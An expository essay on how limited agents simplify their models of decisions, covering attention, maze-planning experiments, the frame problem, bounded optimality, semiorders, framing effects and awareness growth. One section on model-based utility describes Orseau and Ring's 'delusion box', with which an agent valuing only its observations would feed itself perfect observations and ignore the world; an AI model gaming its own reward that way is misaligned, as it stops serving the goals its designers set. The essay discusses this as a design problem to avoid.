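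Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested the theory with displays of this kind in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023). Participants knew how probable each number of red balls was and what each answer would earn in each case, and they could look for as long as they liked. They adjusted their attention to the rewards, as the general theory predicts. But a model that measures the effort of attention by mutual information fitted their behaviour poorly, partly because they found similar displays harder to tell apart. A model in which the effort rises with the similarity of the states fitted better.

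Other economists have derived information costs from how an agent gathers evidence. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) describes work by Hébert and Woodford, and separately by Morris and Strack, on agents that accumulate evidence gradually. They showed that such an agent chooses as if it had acquired all its information at once, under a particular kind of cost function. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, questions the assumption that an agent always knows which option it is choosing. He finds that when options take effort to identify, choices shift towards the features most common among them.

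The courier's limit of 77 minutes therefore depends on a cost function that may be wrong for people. The comparison between the bridge and the traffic is more secure, because once the courier knows whether the bridge is open, a traffic report can't improve the choice and so isn't worth any effort.

### How people simplify a maze

Rational inattention specifies how strongly an agent's acts should depend on the state, but not what its model should contain. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) assigns a value to the model itself. A construal, the paper's term for a simplified model of a task, is a selection from the task's causes and effects. Someone moving a coffee table might include the effect of pulling the table but leave out the effect of bumping into the couch. Their plan would work in the construal,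 but they would back into the couch when they carried it out.

The value of a construal c therefore depends on how its plan works out in the real task:

value of c = U(plan made with c) − (number of effects in c),

where U is the utility of following the plan in the real task. Ho and colleagues call their account value-guided construal. It predicts that people will notice the things that would change their plan and ignore the rest.

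Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, and participants had to move a dot to a goal. The model assigns a penalty of 1 to each step and to each obstacle included, so including an obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than one step. Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals. The researchers solved every maze under all 128, tested each plan in the full maze, and used the results to calculate how likely a participant was to include each obstacle.

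In the first experiment, 161 people each went through twelve mazes, and after each one they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers classified the 84 obstacles twice, first by whether the model gave them a probability above one half, and then by whether their average awareness rating was above the middle of the scale. The two classifications matched far better than chance, with an effect size of 0.52, which statisticians usually consider large. Another 162 people did a version in which the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so they had to plan the whole route in advance. The model again predicted which obstacles they noticed.

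Such ratings might only reflect which obstacles people passed on the way. A third experiment, with 156 people, therefore used mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered a great deal to choosing it. Instead of giving ratings, half the participants took a memory test in which they saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which one had been in the maze. In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles stayed hidden until a participant pointed at them with the mouse. The model predicted what people remembered and how confident they were, as well as which obstacles they looked at and for how long.

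Ho and colleagues also ran controls that involved no planning. Some people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. Others followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped to predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what the control groups remembered, so looking and moving alone can't explain the results.

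They then compared the model with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often standard search programs ran into it. Distance from the route was the strongest of these. In the first experiment, removing it from a statistical model that contained all the predictors worsened the fit by 1,080 points on a standard scale, compared with 499 for removing value-guided construal. Distance also mattered more when people had to plan in advance. But in the mazes designed to separate relevance from distance, value-guided construal mattered most, by 484 points to 72 for awareness and by 112 to 6 for correct recall.

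This is good evidence that people attend to what matters for their plan. It doesn't show that they balance complexity and usefulness optimally, as Ho and colleagues conclude, because people's representations can correlate with the best construal without matching it. A rival account assumes that people add objects to their model as they need them. According to *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026), this account fits the two hidden-obstacle experiments better. Its correlations with what people looked at were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. These experiments are a hard test for value-guided construal because it works from the full maze, while participants couldn't know which obstacles mattered until they had seen them.

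The amount of detail people keep also changes with the task. In the three experiments of *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), behaviour when the task demanded little was best explained by a model in which people keep only a simple summary of what they see. As the demands increased, the best explanation became a model in which people keep the two strongest possibilities, and then one in which they keep the whole range. An experimenter who gives people an easy task may therefore wrongly conclude that they can't represent more detail, when they are sensibly keeping only what the task requires.

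An observer who overlooks such simplifications can also misjudge what people want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes a program that infers people's goals from their routes through a maze where notches affect where they can go. When someone didn't understand the notches, a program built on the assumption that they did was confident and badly wrong about their goals. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the same idea to estimate what a person tends to ignore, such as ice.

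### The frame problem

Ho and colleagues found the best construal by solving each maze 128 times, once for each possible construal. A person who could do that would not need to simplify. A maze with 30 obstacles would have more than a billion construals to try. Ho and colleagues do not explain how people find good construals.

The courier has the same difficulty. A five-minute phone call about the bridge is worth making because it saves 9.25 minutes on average. But the courier needs the detailed table to work this out, and the calculation takes time too. Deciding whether that calculation is worth doing takes another calculation, and so on. Choosing how to simplify a decision is itself a decision that seems to need its own model.

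Researchers in artificial intelligence call a version of this question the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first raised it as the technical question of how to state in logic what an act changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened it with a story about three robots, which Greco (2025) retells in *Humility and Complexity*. Each robot must get its spare battery out of a room that contains a time bomb. The first pulls out the wagon the battery is on, without working out that the bomb, which is on the same wagon, will come too. The second checks the consequences of every act. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The designers teach the third to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still outside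 the room, listing the thousands of things it must ignore, when the bomb explodes.

Greco uses the story to answer the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that finite beings must rely on all-or-nothing beliefs because probabilities are too complicated for them to use widely. Dennett's robots have all-or-nothing beliefs and still fail. Chess involves no probabilities, yet nobody can play it by working through the whole game. Greco concludes that every account of thinking needs two stages. In the first, the agent somehow picks out a small set of questions worth answering. In the second, it answers them, and can do so using ordinary probabilities and expected utilities, at least approximately.

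A sensible agent will give some coherent possibilities a probability of zero. For example, a poker player's model contains only the standard 52 cards, so it rules out an opponent holding any other card. Many philosophers would call this closed-minded. Greco replies that a person with limited powers shows an open mind by being ready to replace the model, and that trying to leave room for everything in advance would ignore those limits.

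This shows where the problem lies but does not solve it. Greco calls the first stage a black box and says it is not remotely well understood. Savage also could not give criteria for choosing small worlds, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

### Searching among small worlds

In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (2013) shows that an agent can sometimes find a good model without comparing every possible model. Her agent forecasts a series of events and has a finite set of possible models. Ideally it would average all their forecasts, weighted by each model's probability given the evidence, but it can only work with two models at a time. It forecasts with its current model, picks another for comparison, and switches if the other is more probable given everything it has observed.

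Laskey proved that if one of the models is correct and the search returns to every model infinitely often, the agent's forecasts will converge on the correct ones with probability 1. This holds even if the agent is very unlikely to try the correct model on any given day. If the search favours models similar to the current one, the agent will make minor adjustments for long periods and then suddenly switch to a very different model. Laskey compares this pattern with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions.

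However, an agent that compares two models on all the evidence must remember everything it has observed. Laskey also considered an agent that compares models only on observations from a trial period of fixed length, and this agent never settles on one model. Suppose the bridge is closed on 20 percent of days, and the courier is comparing a model that gives this figure with one that gives 40 percent. If the courier compares them afresh every five days, the wrong model fits better whenever there are at least two closures, which happens in about 26 percent of trials. With 50-day trials, the wrong model fits better only about 6 percent of the time, but a courier who starts with it must keep it for at least 50 days.

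Long-run convergence is also a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act today. Convergence depends on how the agent picks the next model to try, which Laskey leaves almost entirely open. Her agent also starts with a ready-made set of models, which raises separate problems if none of them is correct. In that case, the version with full memory can be expected to settle on the model whose forecasts score best on average.

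In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (2013) has the agent enlarge a single model for as long as time allows. In his example, someone at an airport can rent an Alfa Romeo or a cheap car worth 2 units of utility. The Alfa is worth 10 if his department pays for it, which has a 40 percent chance, and −1 if he has to pay. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, so he should rent it. Then he remembers that the head of his department will be annoyed, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4. The Alfa's expected utility falls to 0.8, so he should rent the cheap car instead.

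Loui treats each calculation as an argument that a better-informed argument can defeat. A further consideration might then defeat the second argument and restore the first. Loui accepts that spelling out more considerations will often change the choice, whereas he reads Savage as holding that it cannot, because a good small model already takes them into account. When time runs out, the agent acts on the best argument it has.

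He divides the difficulty into two problems and thinks that the name "frame problem" fits neither. The first is how to know which considerations to ignore without examining them, and the second, which he calls Hamlet's problem, is when to stop thinking. An agent that wanted to stop at the best possible moment would have to think about when to stop, then about how long to think about that, and so on. Loui ends this regress by dropping the requirement that the agent stop at the best moment. The agent may reason about its own reasoning if that seems useful, but at some level one "has to take one's chances".

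This is probably close to what people do, but it makes the choice depend on when the agent runs out of time. If the traveller is interrupted after the first calculation, he rents the Alfa. A larger model also doesn't always lead to a better choice than a smaller one, since the next consideration may be misleading until another offsets it. Loui's agent needs a good sense of what to consider first, and Loui assumes that someone has worked this out beforehand.

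The economist Barton Lipman took the regress more literally in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). He put ordinary acts, procedures for choosing acts, procedures for choosing those procedures and all the higher levels into one framework, and showed that under certain conditions the series has a consistent solution. An agent can therefore have a well-defined best choice even when uncertain at every level. But the result does not give a limited agent a method it could carry out, so the courier would still not know whether to make the phone call.

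### Choosing the program instead of the act

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what we evaluate. They first consider three other standards for an agent. A perfectly rational agent always takes the act with the highest expected utility, with no delay for thinking, so it cannot exist outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the act that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel-rational agent chooses the best sequence of calculations for each decision, but that choice may be harder than the decision itself.

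Their own standard is bounded optimality. Let M be the agent's machine, and let each environment E that the agent might face have a probability p(E). A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value of

Σ p(E) × V(program, M, E), summing over all environments E,

where V is the utility of what happens when M runs the program in E. Thinking time needs no separate price, because its effects are already part of what happens. Some program always meets the standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of those that play chess must have the best average results under tournament rules.

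In a simple example from Russell and Subramanian, a machine has three rules for sorting a letter. Rule A takes 2 seconds and produces an answer worth 0.2, rule B takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the machine has exactly 8 seconds, it should run C. If its time is equally likely to run out at any moment in the next 10 seconds, C finishes only 30 percent of the time and is worth 0.21 on average, while B is worth 0.25. The less accurate rule is now better, and the designer has already worked this out, so the machine doesn't have to do so for each letter.

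When an agent doesn't know how much time it has, it can also help to run several rules in order, so that a rough answer is ready early. In a simulation of a mail sorter at around six letters a minute, the best such sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single rule, with no extra computing power. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a limited agent in an unpredictable world should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

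They also describe a general program for a designer who doesn't know how much time the agent will have. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4, 8 and so on. In their example, this program on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the best program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. If answers lose value with delay but there is no deadline, the designer must also specify what quality of answer is good enough, much as for a satisficer.

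On this view, the courier should represent as much detail as the best program the courier's brain could run, judged over all the trips the courier is likely to make. That program may ignore the bridge on a morning when checking it would have saved an hour. This would not show that the courier was irrational if every feasible way of catching such cases would waste more time on other mornings.

A designer still has to choose the agent's program, which requires knowing which environments the agent will face, how probable they are and what counts as success. Russell and Subramanian treat all of this as given, and admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve beyond very simple agents. Natural selection and learning can sometimes replace the designer, since they can favour programs that work without anyone calculating why, but neither guarantees the best program. Bounded optimality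 also gives no guidance for an agent that is already running a poor program, or one that was good before the world changed. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent whose program is too small may never reach a stable design and will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

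## How does a coarse model shape what an agent prefers?

An agent has no preference between things that are the same in its model. But differences too small for the agent to notice can add up to one that it cares about.

### Four hundred and one cups of coffee

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the standard example in 1956. A coffee drinker prefers one cube of sugar to five and is offered 401 cups. The first cup contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The drinker cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube and is indifferent between each cup and the next, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

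Indifference is therefore not transitive for this drinker. Ordinary utility theory has no room for that, because if A has the same utility as B, and B the same as C, then A has the same utility as C. Luce called preferences like the drinker's a semiorder. In the simplest version, the agent prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + 1,

where u measures how well an option suits the agent and the unit is the smallest difference it can notice. For a finite set of options, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that preferences take this form if and only if they meet three conditions:

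- The agent prefers no option to itself.
- If it prefers w to x and y to z, it also prefers w to z or y to x.
- If it prefers x to y and y to z, then any fourth option is either worse than x or better than z.

Strict preference is still transitive under these conditions.

A semiorder differs from a partition, which sorts the cups into fixed groups. Under a partition, indifference stays transitive, because two cups in the same group as a third are in the same group as each other. But every boundary between groups separates two neighbouring cups that taste the same, so the agent would need labels or a scale to apply it. The coffee drinker merges cups according to which two are being compared, without using fixed groups.

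This seems to leave the drinker open to a money pump. Suppose cups A, B and C have u-values of 3, 2.4 and 1.8. The drinker can't tell A from B or B from C, but prefers A to C and would pay 10 cents to exchange C for A. The drinker starts with A. A trader offers B and a cent for A, and the drinker accepts, since the coffee seems the same and the cent is extra. The drinker then accepts C and another cent for B for the same reason, and finally gives the trader C and 10 cents to get A back. The drinker now has the original cup and 8 cents less.

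A drinker who foresees all three offers can refuse the first, because the whole sequence amounts to paying 8 cents for nothing. If the offers come as a surprise, the drinker can still compare each one with the cup they started with. Under this rule, they accept B, refuse C, and end up with B and a cent. At worst, the rule leaves them with coffee one noticeable step below the original. To use it, they need to remember A well or save a few sips of it.

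The drinker can also infer from the offers that A is better than B, because A tastes better than C and B does not. Luce showed that indirect comparisons of this kind yield an ordinary ranking from any semiorder. Real tasters are inconsistent near the limit of what they can notice, so they would need many trials to rank all 401 cups this way. The money pump works only against someone who judges each trade without drawing conclusions from the others.

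An agent may also be able to tell two options apart and still have no view about which is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss people who compare pairs of answers from a language model to produce training data. These people usually have to pick one answer, even if they find the two incomparable. They may then pick differently when they see the same pair again, and a system that learns from their choices will model them as less rational than they are. The coffee drinker, who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, would choose just as erratically. Adding a small bonus to one option can help to separate the two cases, because a cent is enough to settle the choice between two cups that taste the same but rarely settles a choice between two careers.

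### Splitting an event raises its weight

How an agent divides up events can also change its preferences. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007; published in *Econometrica* in 2010) compares two descriptions of the same health insurance. One lists "surgery". The other lists "laminotomy", a type of spinal operation, and "other surgeries", and covers both on identical terms. A consumer who had never heard of laminotomies, or hadn't thought of them, might pay more for the insurance under the second description.

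In their theory, the agent attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E. Given a list of events E₁, …, Eₙ that covers every possibility, its credence in Eᵢ is

ν(Eᵢ) / Σ ν(Eⱼ), summing over all events Eⱼ on the list.

The agent then maximizes expected utility with these credences. The weights need not add up, so the weight of "surgery" can differ from the combined weight of its parts. Here is an example with made-up weights:

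| Event | Weight | Credence with the short list | Credence with the long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2 | 20% | not listed |
| Laminotomy | 1 | not listed | 9% |
| Other surgery | 2 | not listed | 18% |
| Prenatal care | 2 | 20% | 18% |
| No claim | 6 | 60% | 55% |

Splitting surgery into two entries raises the consumer's total credence in it from 20 to 27 percent. If the policy pays $10,000 for any operation and the consumer values it at its expected payment, the policy's value rises from $2,000 to about $2,730. Prenatal care and "no claim" both become less probable, but one remains three times as probable as the other. In Ahn and Ergin's theory, changing how a list describes one part of the possibilities never changes the relative credences of the events in the rest.

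With either list, this consumer maximizes expected utility perfectly, so an observer could detect the problem only by comparing choices across lists. That is difficult with one person, because someone who has read about laminotomies can't be made to forget them. Ahn and Ergin therefore separate the case where descriptions only become more detailed from the case where an observer can study every description, for instance by giving different lists to different people.

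If the weights do add up, the description makes no difference and the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. At the other extreme, every listed event gets the same weight. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert reasoned this way when he listed three cases for two tosses of a coin (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, no heads) and concluded that the chance of at least one head was 2/3. The correct answer is 3/4, because the first case covers two of the four equally likely sequences.

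Ahn and Ergin also describe a compromise, ν(E) = α × μ(E) + (1 − α), where μ is an ordinary probability and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, d'Alembert's list gives weights of 0.75, 0.625 and 0.625, and the chance of at least one head becomes 1.375 / 2, or about 0.69. This agent knows something about coins but still leans towards giving each item on the list equal probability.

The theory builds on work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who called these weights "support". In one of their experiments, people rated the strength of basketball teams from 1 to 100 and separately judged the chance that one team would beat another at home. The ratio of the two teams' ratings accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the judgments in the combined data. In this case, researchers could measure the weights independently of the probabilities that the theory uses them to explain.

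### Experiments with lists

In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that rewording a question changed the possibilities people had in mind. People tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, but seven when asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. Splitting the probability equally among them gives the same event 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second.

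Their samples were small, at between 42 and 144 people in the four studies that Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated with 603 Americans. The results for three of the questions were:

| Question | Original: yes-or-no wording | Original: list wording | Repeat: yes-or-no wording | Repeat: list wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the warmest day be a weekday? (mean) | 61% | 72% | 57% | 67% |
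| Will an applicant get one of 10 jobs for 100 people? (median) | 40% | 23% | 70% | 50% |
| Share who bet on one stock out of 30 to rise most | 23% | 11% | 21% | 24% |

The first question can rule out the explanation that list wording makes everything seem less likely, because there the wording should raise the answer from 1/2 towards 5/7.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects. On the question about Sunday, the mean answers were 32 and 27 percent. They found no clear difference in judgments about the stock or in choices between betting on it and taking a sure $10. Unlike the original experimenters, Ding and Feldman did not pay any participants according to their choices, and they asked each participant all the questions in one sitting. Participants who happened to see the stock question first gave mean answers of 22 and 14 percent with the two wordings,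 though only one of two statistical tests met the stricter standard Ding and Feldman had set for this analysis. Earlier questions may therefore have weakened the effect for everyone else. Still, the evidence that wording changes judgments is stronger than the evidence that it changes choices.

Such errors can persist even in a market, where traders have an incentive to correct them. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) tested this by letting people trade assets whose prices reflect the probability of an event. The Journalist's Resource article of the same name gives prices from a market on the temperature in Münster. An asset for 20 to 23.9 degrees traded at 0.354 and one for 24 degrees or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. In a separate group of traders, a single asset for the whole range above 20 degrees traded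 at 0.707. Anyone with access to both groups could have bought the single asset, sold the two parts, and kept the difference of 0.143 whatever the weather. Nobody could make this trade and so correct the prices, because each group traded on only one version of the list.

In this experiment, which had 192 participants, splitting a range raised its price by an average of 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for financial events. In a second experiment, 456 people traded for several weeks on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. Their own probability judgments showed the same pattern, with median gaps of 0.20 and 0.15.

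The other two data sets came from real markets, where nobody had varied the lists. In 153 markets on economic statistics, prices predicted the results adequately but were biased towards equal probabilities for all the listed ranges. The last data set covered horse races from 1992 to 2001, with 6.3 million starts according to Caltech. Bettors overrated long shots more in races with fewer horses, as they would if they leaned towards giving each horse an equal chance. Bettors could have other reasons for this. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a special theory might explain any one of their four results, but argue that no alternative explains them all. The experiments are stronger evidence than the market data because the researchers controlled how the events were grouped.

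People can behave like this even when their model has no gap. The consumer may never have heard of a laminotomy, but everyone knows the days of the week. Car mechanics have shown the same effect when judging why a car won't start. Ahn and Ergin suggest that mechanics overlook familiar faults until a list mentions them, and that the wording about Sunday changes how prominent the other days are. Knowledge seems to reduce the effect. In an experiment Ahn and Ergin cite, business students at Duke University judged the probability of different salary ranges. Their answers depended heavily on how finely the list divided the salaries of Harvard law graduates, and much less on how it divided those of graduates from their own programme.

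A consumer may have good reason to think surgery is more likely after reading about laminotomies. They may have learned of an illness they could get, or reasonably inferred that insurers list common operations. But people learn nothing about next week's weather from a mention of Monday, so if they change their estimate because of it, they violate the requirement that a choice should not depend on how one divides up the same possibilities.

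### Options known only in outline

So far we have assumed the agent knows what each option would bring in each listed event. Often it has only a general description of the outcome, such as "an apple" or "a job in Leeds", which covers better and worse instances. It can value the description at an average of the instances' values, or at the value of the worst instance.

In *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, Minardi and Savochkin (2016) study an agent that groups states into broader contingencies and, in one version of their theory, values an act by its weighted average within each. Their example is an investor who can buy a share that pays a single dividend at the end of the year. The dividend is $4 if demand is strong and the firm expands, $2 if demand is strong and the firm doesn't expand, and $1 if demand is weak. A mid-year report will show low profits if demand is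 weak or if the firm is spending money to expand.

Suppose these three states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the investor thinks only in terms of strong and weak demand. Within "strong demand", expansion has a weight of 0.4 and no expansion 0.6, so the average dividend is $2.80. The share is then worth 0.5 × 2.80 + 0.5 × 1 = $1.90, exactly what a fully informed analyst would say. The problem appears when the report arrives. In the theory, the investor keeps a contingency only if enough of its weight fits the news. We can set the threshold at a half:

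| Mid-year report | Investor's value of the share | Analyst's value of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Low profit | $1.00 | $1.86 |
| High profit | $2.80 | $2.00 |

After a low-profit report, the investor discards the strong-demand contingency because only 0.4 of its weight fits the news, and so forgets that the firm may be expanding. If the report shows high profit instead, the investor keeps the whole contingency, including the $4 dividend that is no longer possible. An agent with correct averages can therefore still make mistakes when it receives news about distinctions its model lacks. An observer can use these mistakes to infer which contingencies the investor considers, even though the investor's choices before the report look entirely normal.

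Minardi and Savochkin's general theory also allows the agent to judge each contingency by its worst case, perhaps because it knows that its understanding is coarse. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, examine this kind of caution without assuming probabilities or even a list of states. They start from an agent's ranking of descriptions, which can be combined with "and" and "or". Under the cautious rule, description a is at least as good as description b if, for every outcome that fits a, some outcome that fits b is no better. When each description has a worst outcome, the agent compares those worst outcomes.

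Suppose a shop stocks crisp apples worth 9 to a customer, ordinary apples worth 8 and rotten ones worth 1, along with ripe bananas worth 7 and overripe ones worth 4. If each kind is weighted equally, the average apple is worth 6 and the average banana 5.5, so a customer who uses averages asks for an apple. A cautious customer compares the worst apple, worth 1, with the worst banana, worth 4, and asks for a banana. If the shop offers "a crisp apple", both customers prefer it to a banana.

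Piermont and Pivato prove that an agent's ranking follows the cautious rule, for some set of outcomes and some ranking of them, if and only if it meets two conditions:

- A more specific description is always at least as good as a less specific one that covers it.
- If the agent prefers a to b and also prefers a′ to b, it prefers "a or a′" to b.

An observer who sees only this ranking of descriptions can reconstruct a ranking of the outcomes, even if no description is detailed enough to single out one outcome. The observer represents each outcome by all the descriptions true of it. Outcome x is then at least as good as outcome y if, for every description true of y, the agent likes some description true of x at least as much. For example, "a fruit", "an apple" and "a crisp apple" are all true of a crisp apple. The first two guarantee only 1, so its place in the ranking comes from "a crisp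 apple", which guarantees 9. If a third condition holds, there is a unique simplest reconstruction, which makes only the distinctions that the agent's ranking requires. This condition always holds if the language can express what one description covers and another does not.

The observer learns only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another, and cannot separate two outcomes that fit the same descriptions. The first condition is also demanding, since it implies that a customer promised "an apple" loses nothing on hearing that it will be rotten, because a cautious customer had already assumed the worst. A customer who uses averages would lower its value from 6 to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to anyone who is disappointed by bad news about an option, because they break this condition.

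Caution makes most sense when someone with opposing interests fills in the details, as when two firms negotiate a contract. If the agent or an ally fills them in, the agent should judge an option by its best instance instead. A customer free to pick any apple in the shop should value "an apple" at 9. Piermont and Pivato note that reversing their conditions gives a matching theorem for this case.

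### Valuing what nobody observes

All of these agents value things they could eventually check by tasting the coffee or receiving the dividend. People also value things they never observe directly, such as a friend's happiness. They infer it from seeing the friend smile or hearing that work is going well. Statisticians call a quantity like this, which a model contains but nobody measures, a latent variable. In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that human values are largely about the latent variables in people's own models. The pointers problem is his name for the difficulty of saying what these variables correspond to in the world.

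Bill Hibbard had already proposed designing artificial agents that value things in this way in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). He was responding to an argument by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others. An agent whose utility depends only on its observations will use the box to give itself perfect observations and ignore the world. Hibbard contrasted this with his concern for his dogs, who were out of sight as he wrote but whom he believed to be resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. This concern gave him a reason to avoid delusions, since they would prevent him from knowing how the dogs were.

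His proposed agent first learns a model q from its history h of acts and observations, and then calculates utility from the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summing over all histories z of those states.

To illustrate this, he describes a world with three yes-or-no variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent earns 1 each time its act matches the third variable, which always equals the previous value of one of the visible variables. An agent that keeps watching can always match it. If the agent switches on the delusion box, it must extrapolate from what it last saw. The world departs from its usual pattern 1 percent of the time, so the agent's guesses get steadily less reliable. The agent foresees this and leaves the box off.

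The desire for accurate information in this example comes partly from the task, which is to guess correctly. Caring about a friend involves no such task. Suppose you have a credence of 0.7 that a friend is happy, and you assign a value of 1 to the friend being happy and 0 to the friend being unhappy. Calling to find out does not by itself change the expected value of 0.7. Now suppose that a visit is certain to cheer the friend up but lowers the total value by 0.1. Visiting without calling has an expected value of 0.9. Calling first and visiting only if the friend is unhappy has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the call adds 0.07. Arranging to receive a fake cheerful message would add nothing, because you would know it was fake, and it would appeal only to someone who valued the message itself.

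Hibbard acknowledges that his examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves, and that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further reason to observe it. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must therefore contain a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent will later try to match to something in the model, and it may find no match or several.

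People's values can also be mistaken, but some are only hard to specify. A value isn't mistaken just because it concerns something people can't observe. A friend's happiness is real even though others have to infer it, and people treat it as something they can be wrong about. Someone who learns that a seemingly cheerful friend was miserable all along doesn't conclude that everything was fine as long as they believed the friend was happy.

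A value rests on a mistake if its variable matches nothing in the world. A family that leaves out food to please a household spirit cannot succeed, however carefully they observe the house, because no such spirit exists. The error is in the family's model, and correcting it does not settle what they should care about instead. They might find that they had wanted to honour a grandmother's custom, or that they no longer have any reason to leave out food.

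A variable that matches several things causes a different problem. "Happiness" may cover both a friend's mood and how satisfied the friend is with life. The two usually go together, so a model that merges them works well enough. But a friend studying for a difficult exam may be miserable every day and still satisfied with life. If a person wants this friend to be happy, their values don't yet determine whether to encourage the friend to give up. Observing the friend more won't settle this, because the missing distinction is in what the person wants. An agent whose values are defined over one model faces this difficulty on a larger scale when it moves to a new model that contains nothing matching the old variables. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

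## What should change when an agent discovers what its model left out?

Most discoveries are less drastic than an ontological crisis, because the agent keeps its old model and only notices a gap in it. Suppose a gardener finds holes in her lettuces and assigns a credence of 0.8 to slugs as the cause and 0.2 to caterpillars. Then a neighbour mentions pigeons, which she hadn't considered.

She can't use Bayes' rule to decide what to do next, because it only rules out possibilities already on her list or shifts credence among them, and pigeons weren't on it. If she had listed them with a credence of zero, that credence would have stayed at zero whatever she saw.

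Awareness growth means coming to consider new possibilities or distinctions. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson separate two kinds, refinement and expansion. Someone thinking of going to the cinema believes that tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If she realises that the language may be easy or difficult, each of the four splits in two, which is refinement. If she realises instead that the film might be a drama, she adds two possibilities that her old list did not cover, which is expansion. The gardener's discovery is also an expansion.

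### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which appeared in a journal in 2013. They propose that the ratios between old probabilities stay fixed:

P₁(s) / P₁(t) = P₀(s) / P₀(t),

where P₀ and P₁ are the agent's credences before and after the discovery, and s and t are any two old states that it considered possible. If the gardener gives pigeons a credence of 0.1, slugs fall to 0.72 and caterpillars to 0.18, so slugs are still four times as probable. If she later rules pigeons out, Bayes' rule takes her back to 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2. This is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism.

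In their theory, a state specifies what consequence each available act would have. A courier with two acts (bridge and detour) and two consequences (on time and late) has 2² = 4 states. Discovering a new consequence expands the model. If the courier realises that a parcel could also arrive damaged, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. Discovering a new act refines the model instead. If the courier, still with two consequences, learns of a ferry, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits according to whether the ferry would be on time or late.

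An agent can also discover a link that it had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever but did not suspect that the bowls helped spread it by giving the mosquitoes that carried it a place to breed. In a case like this, a state that had zero probability gets a positive probability.

Karni and Vierø derive their rule from conditions on preferences:

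- At each stage of awareness, the agent's preferences satisfy the usual conditions for maximizing expected utility.
- The agent's ranking of lotteries with known chances of old consequences does not change.
- If two acts differ only in the old states and have the same result in every new state, the agent ranks them as it did before.

(When a new act splits the old states, a similar condition applies to bets on the groups of states that replace them.)

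The gardener's case shows how the ratios follow. Before the neighbour spoke, the gardener would have been indifferent between winning £1 if slugs were to blame and winning £4 if caterpillars were, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. (This assumes her utility is proportional to money for such small sums.) Neither bet pays anything if the culprit is a pigeon, so by the third condition she is still indifferent. By the second condition, £4 is still worth four times as much to her as £1. Slugs must therefore still be four times as probable as caterpillars.

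When an agent splits a state into finer ones, their probabilities should add up to the state's old probability. The insurance customer in Ahn and Ergin's theory violates this requirement by assigning surgery a higher probability when the list mentions a particular operation.

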